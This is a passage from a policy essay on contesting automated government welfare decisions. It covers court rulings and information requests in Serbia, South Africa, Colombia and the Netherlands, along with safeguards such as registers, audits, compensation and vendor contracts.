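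Serbia's information commissioner has had less effect. A 11 Initiative asked the welfare ministry for the Social Card's algorithm and source code in June 2022. The ministry refused, citing information security, copyright, trade secrets and its contract with the supplier. The commissioner annulled two refusals, but each time he told the ministry to decide again instead of ordering it to hand over the code. In the second decision he asked the ministry to show why secrecy mattered more than the public's right to know. An agency told only to reconsider can refuse again for a new reason. In June 2026, A 11 Initiative still said the algorithm had not been disclosed.

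An ombudsman can accomplish more by going to court. Poland's ombudsman challenged the profiling of unemployed people before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the state should have set the rules for profiling in a statute rather than a ministerial regulation. The government ended the scheme the following year.

### What courts ordered and what followed

On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of South Africa's High Court struck down much of the grant system, ruling largely in favour of the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group. Both sides accepted that the government's databases were out of date, and he found it absurd to expect poor applicants to correct the state's own records. He noted that the bank check did not account for why money had arrived, and that the grants agency had called the check a blunt instrument. Officials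 also had no rule for cases where the database and bank checks disagreed, which left them with unlimited discretion.

The judge then asked why the state kept using checks it knew to be faulty. More than 18.3 million people were poor enough to qualify, but the government had budgeted for 10.5 million. When it tightened the rules in April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. He concluded that the checks were meant to keep eligible people out and save money.

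The judge declared the database and bank checks invalid and ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices. He also deleted the word "not" from the appeals rule, so people may now submit new evidence when they appeal. Between 10% and 15% of successful applicants were going unpaid each month, and he gave the agency four months to produce a plan for paying them.

The state's arguments had some force. It said that a scheme paying millions of people needs checks against fraud, and that counting only regular payments as income would add as much as R60 billion a year to the cost. It conceded that the existing right of appeal was too narrow, but said that a wider one would correct the errors.

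Few of those orders have taken effect, because an appeal normally suspends a South African court's order. allAfrica reported that the judge let the government appeal in March 2025 because the case was complex and serious. Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026) that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Treasury now put the cost of the ruling at up to R139 billion a year. Three months later the court had not given judgment. Damons reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026) that the government had extended the grant to March 2028 and was holding back a permanent replacement until the court ruled. The woman with the R700 deposit would have had a strong case in January 2025, but nearly two years later she may still face the same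 bank check.

Colombia, near or below the low-trust threshold in recent OECD surveys, has the clearest ruling on secrecy. The authorities refused to give Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía the source code of CoronApp, the government's pandemic app. On 26 February 2025, three judges of the Constitutional Court ruled in his favour in *Sentencia T-067 de 2025* (2025). According to *Algorithmic transparency*, a summary by the Colombian law firm OlarteMoure, they found that releasing the code would endanger neither security nor users' personal data, so the refusal had violated his right to public information.

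The judges also set a general standard that public bodies using automated decision systems must start from maximum disclosure. In each case, they must look for the measure that gives the public the most access without disproportionate harm to other rights.

By the time of the ruling, Colombia's health emergency had been over for more than two years, so the code was mainly of historical interest. The wider order has more practical value. It led the inspector general's office (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) to issue standards for state algorithms, *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado*, on 30 September 2025. The inspector general can discipline public servants, so an agency that ignores the standards may face the consequences that Bovens's definition requires. One man's request about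 an app thus led to rules for the whole state, but source code mostly helps experts, and a refused applicant would still need reasons she can understand.

In Serbia, the Constitutional Court had still not ruled by June 2026 on a challenge to the Social Card law, which remains in force. The A 11 Initiative asked the court to review the law in April 2022, partly because of the amount of personal data that the system processes. Eight organisations supported the challenge that November with a legal opinion. Amnesty International (2023), one of the eight, argued that the system lacked transparency and safeguards against arbitrary decisions and could discriminate against Roma. According to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, the government replied that the register is merely a "legal source of facts" and that no algorithm decides claims.

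Critics of Serbia's government doubt that the court is independent. Biljana Đorđević, an opposition politician, says that it has ignored the opposition's requests for years (Jakonic 2026, *Đorđević*). In an opinion article, *Šta sa ovakvim Ustavnim sudom?* (2026), Miodrag Jovanović called on the court's president to resign, along with judges who owed their standing to loyalty. Statements by opponents do not prove bias, but they do mean that a ruling in favour of the Social Card would reassure few of the people who distrust it.

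A case about one person's assistance would go to Serbia's Administrative Court. The court had 199,359 cases to deal with in 2025, according to its annual report (Управни суд, *Годишњи извештај о раду Управног суда по материјама*, 2026), and began 2026 with 156,443 unresolved, according to its half-year report (Управни суд, *Шестомесечни извештај о раду Управног суда по материјама*, 2026). It therefore closed about 42,900 cases in 2025. At that pace, the backlog alone would take more than three and a half years to clear, and a person who waited that long for €100 a month would have gone without about €4,400.

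In October 2026 a resident of Banja Luka, in Bosnia and Herzegovina, won a case against the finance ministry's rulebook for a similar database of social and other cash payments. The constitutional court of Republika Srpska, one of the country's two entities, found that the rulebook went beyond the ministry's legal powers, according to Klix.ba's *Banjalučanin osporio pravilnik o socijalnoj karti i dobio pred Ustavnim sudom* (2026).

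The Dutch case on System Risk Indication (SyRI) is an example of a court ruling in a higher-trust state. SyRI combined records from many agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the state used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Nobody had to tell people they appeared in a risk report. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how it worked or whether it discriminated.

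The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI, so the judgment took full effect within months. But in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", that lets public bodies and companies pool data to fight fraud and organised crime.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

A public register lists the algorithms that agencies use so that people know what to ask about, but agencies often fail to fill it in. Britain, which met the low-trust threshold in the OECD's 2023 survey, made its register compulsory for central departments in February 2024. Nine months later, The Guardian reported that no department had added an entry since. Departments published a first batch within weeks of the story. In Colombia, Juan David Gutiérrez and Sarah Muñoz-Cadena (2023) used public sources to map 113 automated systems in the public sector. Outsiders can evidently compile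 part of a register, but they cannot list systems that agencies never mention.

Publishing the weights lets people test a system more directly. For *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), Wired and its partners obtained the model the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. They changed one trait at a time and found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. An agency that fears manipulation like that seen in Colombia's poverty scores can instead give the weights to an auditor and publish the test results.

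The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in 2022, and six failed its basic requirements. But an audit changes little if only the agency reads it. Kenya's health authority launched its model despite IDinsight's warning, and the public learned of that warning only because reporters obtained the report.

Independent access to data has the best record for contesting automated decisions in a poorer state, because it let outsiders measure the errors in Kenya's model without the authority's consent. In Serbia, by contrast, A 11 Initiative has to ask the ministry each year even for basic figures such as the number of recipients.

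Compensation gives an agency a reason to avoid mistakes that would otherwise save it money. Most of the evidence on it comes from rich, higher-trust countries. In 2025 Australia's government agreed to pay Robodebt's victims A$475 million on top of the 2021 settlement. The Dutch state offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, though many waited years for a full assessment of their losses. A state that cannot afford a wider grant would struggle to pay this much, but it can repay what it wrongly withheld, with interest.

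Under a sunset clause, a system's legal basis expires unless lawmakers renew it. Judging by the South African grant, renewal can become automatic. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as a temporary measure and has extended it repeatedly, now to 2028, while defending the faulty checks in court. An expiry date will probably work better if the law also makes renewal depend on a published test of errors.

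The European Union's AI Act combines several of these safeguards. Agencies that use high-risk systems, including many welfare and police tools, will have to register them, keep a person in charge and explain the system's part in a decision to anyone it seriously affects. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties for EU members, including Bulgaria, Romania and Greece. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as welfare and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A system like South Africa's bank check might therefore fall outside the Act if used in the EU, although existing data protection law would still apply.

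### Vendors and lenders

A citizen can sue a ministry, but the company that built the ministry's system may have no legal duty to her. Kenya's new health insurance scheme depends on digital infrastructure that a consortium of companies is supplying for more than KSh 100 billion (about €668 million). In 2025, Kenya's Auditor-General warned that the government would neither own nor control the system it was paying for. An agency in that position may be unable to correct the software it uses, even under a court order. In Serbia, a ministry cited its contract with the supplier as a reason to refuse disclosure.

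Governments can avoid that excuse by writing the right to disclose, audit and alter a system into the contract. Colombia's new standards may help. Cuatrecasas' *Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025) explains that they apply to everyone subject to the country's transparency law. That law covers private bodies that provide public services. It also covers private bodies that receive public funds, but only for information connected with those funds.

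Lenders are even harder to challenge. According to Amnesty International, the World Bank has funded Serbia's Social Card. It has also funded Jordan's means-tested transfers, and its economists helped spread proxy means tests. A Serbian who loses her assistance cannot vote out the Bank's directors, and the Bank has broad immunity from lawsuits in the countries that borrow from it. Since 1993, people harmed by a Bank project have been able to complain to its Inspection Panel, which investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies and reports to its board. The panel cannot restore anyone's benefits or give orders to a borrowing government.

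Lenders could put more pressure on governments than most domestic forums can. A bank can make its loan conditional on working appeals and published error tests, and withhold money if the government doesn't provide them. Few ombudsmen can do this. But if the lender mainly wants a cheaper scheme, the government will have to show it savings, while no one holds the government accountable for wrong refusals.

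### Whether to build the checks first

Some argue that weak states should build courts, auditors and data authorities before they automate decisions about people. Software errors affect more people than a clerk's do, and a state that cannot discipline its own clerks is unlikely to control its contractors. Systems are also hard to remove once a ministry has closed its service counters and signed a long contract. In Kenya, three High Court judges declared the law behind the new health scheme unconstitutional in July 2024, mainly because the public had too little say in making it. The Court of Appeal suspended their ruling, and the scheme started that October.

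The argument against waiting for better courts is that people suffer in the meantime. Clerks who demand bribes don't give written reasons either, and their victims can seldom appeal. In Andhra Pradesh, another decade spent improving the courts would have meant another decade of stolen wages. The people who hear challenges also learn by handling cases, as they did in Colombia. And strong institutions do not guarantee quick correction, since the Dutch childcare benefits scandal went on for years despite them.

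Whether a state should wait before adopting an automated system should depend on what the system's mistakes do and how easily the state can undo them. Togo's emergency payments could leave out a poor person, which was serious, but nobody lost money they already had. Cancelling food rations or demanding repayment can ruin a family before any forum hears the case. Live face recognition gives a government power over its critics and would end few of the abuses citizens suffer in ordinary offices. The case for waiting is strong for repayment demands and live face recognition, and weak for a system that prints land certificates.

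Some checks do not need an independent judge. An agency can state the exact record behind a refusal, accept new evidence, continue payments until somebody has checked an alert, keep a counter open, and test the system on a few thousand known cases before launch. Andhra Pradesh protected genuine claimants by providing a fallback for people without a biometric card, a protection Jharkhand largely lacked. These measures will not stop a minister who wants the errors, and where citizens have reason to suspect one does, they need a forum with power over the minister. But most of the measures cost little, so a ministry that refuses them should have to explain why.
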